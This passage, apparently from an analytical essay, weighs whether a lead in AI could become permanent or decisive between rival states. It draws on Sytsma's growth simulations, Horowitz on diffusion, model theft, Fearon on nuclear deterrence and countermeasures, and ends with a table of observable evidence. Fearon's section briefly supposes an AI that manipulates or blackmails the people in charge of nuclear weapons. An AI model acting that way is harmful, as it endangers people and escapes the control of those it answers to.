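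The upper limit of 0.50 also seems too high. Sytsma derives it from an estimate of a constant difference between the growth rates of the leader's and the follower's technology. But λₓ multiplies the existing gap, so the difference in growth rates increases as the gap widens. If the leader starts 13% ahead, a constant difference of 0.5 a year would make its technology about 170 times as good as the follower's after ten years, whereas a λₓ of 0.5 would make it about 75 million times as good.

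β and ρ range from 0 to 1, and Sytsma acknowledges that there is no historical evidence for either. Their average product is 0.25, but without self-improvement λₓλ_z can't be more than 0.108. When hardware is plentiful, about 86% of random draws without self-improvement therefore lead to a growing gap. The simulations are better evidence that several mechanisms could make a lead permanent than of how likely this is.

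Sytsma assumes that AI can do any job a person can do, that it stays under its owners' control, and that the strength of each feedback never changes. Sytsma also assumes that the blocs don't trade goods and that there is no third country to ally with the follower. Sytsma finds that a lead can still become permanent if AI replaces human workers only imperfectly, though this might take longer. If catching up became easier as the gap widened, the gap could stop growing at some very large size.

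### The case for diffusion

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz, who has studied the history of weapons, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine, which had uses in almost every industry. If companies develop AI for ordinary customers and armies can adapt the same algorithms, he expects it to spread quickly and first-mover advantages to be small. The gap between the United States, China and other countries might even narrow. He compares this to the competition in steel and chemicals in the late 19th century.

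He also writes that first-mover advantages would be larger than he expects if the most important military systems came from secret defense research, or if the computing power for advanced AI became too expensive for all but the richest companies and countries. AI today comes mainly from companies that sell it to the public, as his main argument assumes, but few organizations can afford to train the best models. High costs keep out poor followers more than rich ones, so they might leave two countries far ahead of the rest but close to each other.

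Horowitz wrote in 2018 about narrow AI, meaning systems for a single task such as playing Go. Today's leading models can write software, attack computer networks and help with research. His reasoning about commercial technology still applies to them, but he wasn't considering a technology that might speed up its own development.

The lags between AI models suggest that diffusion is faster than Sytsma assumes. If a follower closes its technology gap at a rate of *k* per year and makes a share *s* of its progress through its own research, its lag will settle at (1 − *s*)/*k* years. A six-month lag therefore implies that *k* is 2(1 − *s*), or 1 if half of the follower's progress comes from its own research. The fastest rate in Sytsma's simulations is 0.3, based on how quickly companies' research loses its value. Setting λₓ to −1 would reduce the share of draws that lead to a growing gap from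 about 86% to about 45%, again with plentiful hardware and no self-improvement. This estimate is based on models rather than whole economies, so it's a rough guide at best.

### Theft and what rivals can do with it

Theft can shorten a lag in a single step. Suppose a rival is six months behind and ability doubles every month, which gives the leader a 64-fold advantage. If the rival's spies copy the leader's model a month after it is finished and need another month to get it running, the lag falls to two months and the advantage to 4-fold. The rival still needs enough chips to run the model, and the advantage grows again if the next theft takes longer.

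Kokotajlo expects AI to speed up theft much less than research. New software might help spies, but a human spy still needs years to reach a trusted position. If each theft took a year to arrange and ability doubled every month, the leader would be up to 12 doublings ahead by the time the next theft succeeded. Kokotajlo is not very confident that theft will lag behind research, because AI could also make hacking easier.

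Followers also need to understand what they have stolen. Some readers of Kokotajlo's article thought that a few months might not be enough for engineers to learn to use the leader's code well, while others expected AI tools to shorten the learning time too. Bostrom suggests that a rival can fall so far behind that it can no longer use the leader's ideas, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the riders in front. If so, imitation would be fastest when the gap is small and might fail when the gap is large, which is when followers need it most.

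### Would a rival have an answer?

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon disputes that AI would bring the kind of military advantage that Aschenbrenner predicts in *Situational Awareness*.

Fearon argues that a country that can destroy some of its enemy's cities is too dangerous to invade, however good the enemy's drones are. To remove this threat, the country leading in AI would have to find and destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, or intercept every one that was launched. It could never test such a plan under real conditions. The rival could keep its control systems off any network, build decoys, move its weapons at random or smuggle small bombs into the leading country's cities in advance.

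He adds that even with a brilliant design for a weapon, somebody still has to build the factories, and the armed forces have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the weapon. These delays would give a rival time to respond.

The argument is strong when the target of an invasion has nuclear weapons, but most countries have none. Fearon also admits he has no answer to an AI that could manipulate or blackmail the people in charge of nuclear weapons. He considers mass subversion one of the main dangers of advanced AI, along with terrorists getting weapons of mass destruction. A lead could therefore give the leader a great deal of power over a rival it still couldn't conquer.

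A rival might also act before the leader's advantage is complete. In the same volume, Kreps and colleagues include warnings from Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage that a state might attack first if it believed a competitor was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons. Such a belief could start a war even if it were wrong. Bostrom likewise expects powerful states to consider stealing or destroying foreign projects that seem close to a takeoff.

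Sytsma tested economic countermeasures by letting the follower act once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest package restricted the leader's hardware and slowed its research. It kept the leader from becoming 100 times as rich in 93% of cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12% of cases with it. Acting earlier helped in both scenarios. But it's hard to see how a country with a fifth of the leader's income could cut off the leader's chip supply unless it or an ally controlled something the leader couldn't make. The measures look more like those the United States, as the leader, now uses against China.

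### What evidence would show that AI is different?

Most arguments that a lead in AI could be decisive claim that AI differs from earlier technologies in some specific way, and each claim should have observable consequences.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up AI research | Doubling times get shorter over several generations of models without a matching increase in researchers or chips |
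| Followers don't speed up as much as the leader | Lags stay the same in months while doubling times get shorter, so *L*/*d* rises |
| A company can keep its discoveries secret | Rivals take much longer to match unpublished methods than published ones |
| Wider use makes AI better | Developers that gain many users improve faster than others with similar computing power |
| AI can replace workers without a long reorganization | Companies' output rises soon after they start using more AI, with few new staff |
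| Better AI can overcome countermeasures | Teams with a newer model keep winning realistic military exercises after their opponents have had time to adapt |

A shorter doubling time would support the idea that AI speeds up research, but it wouldn't by itself make a lead more valuable, because the follower might be speeding up just as much. To tell whether a lead had become more valuable, researchers would have to measure *L* and *d* for the same models over the same period.

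Public test scores can already be used to estimate how fast the leader is improving and how far behind its rivals are, but only for models that companies release. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" and keep their best work to themselves. The public scores would then make the leader seem to be slowing down and its rivals catching up, even though its real lead was growing.
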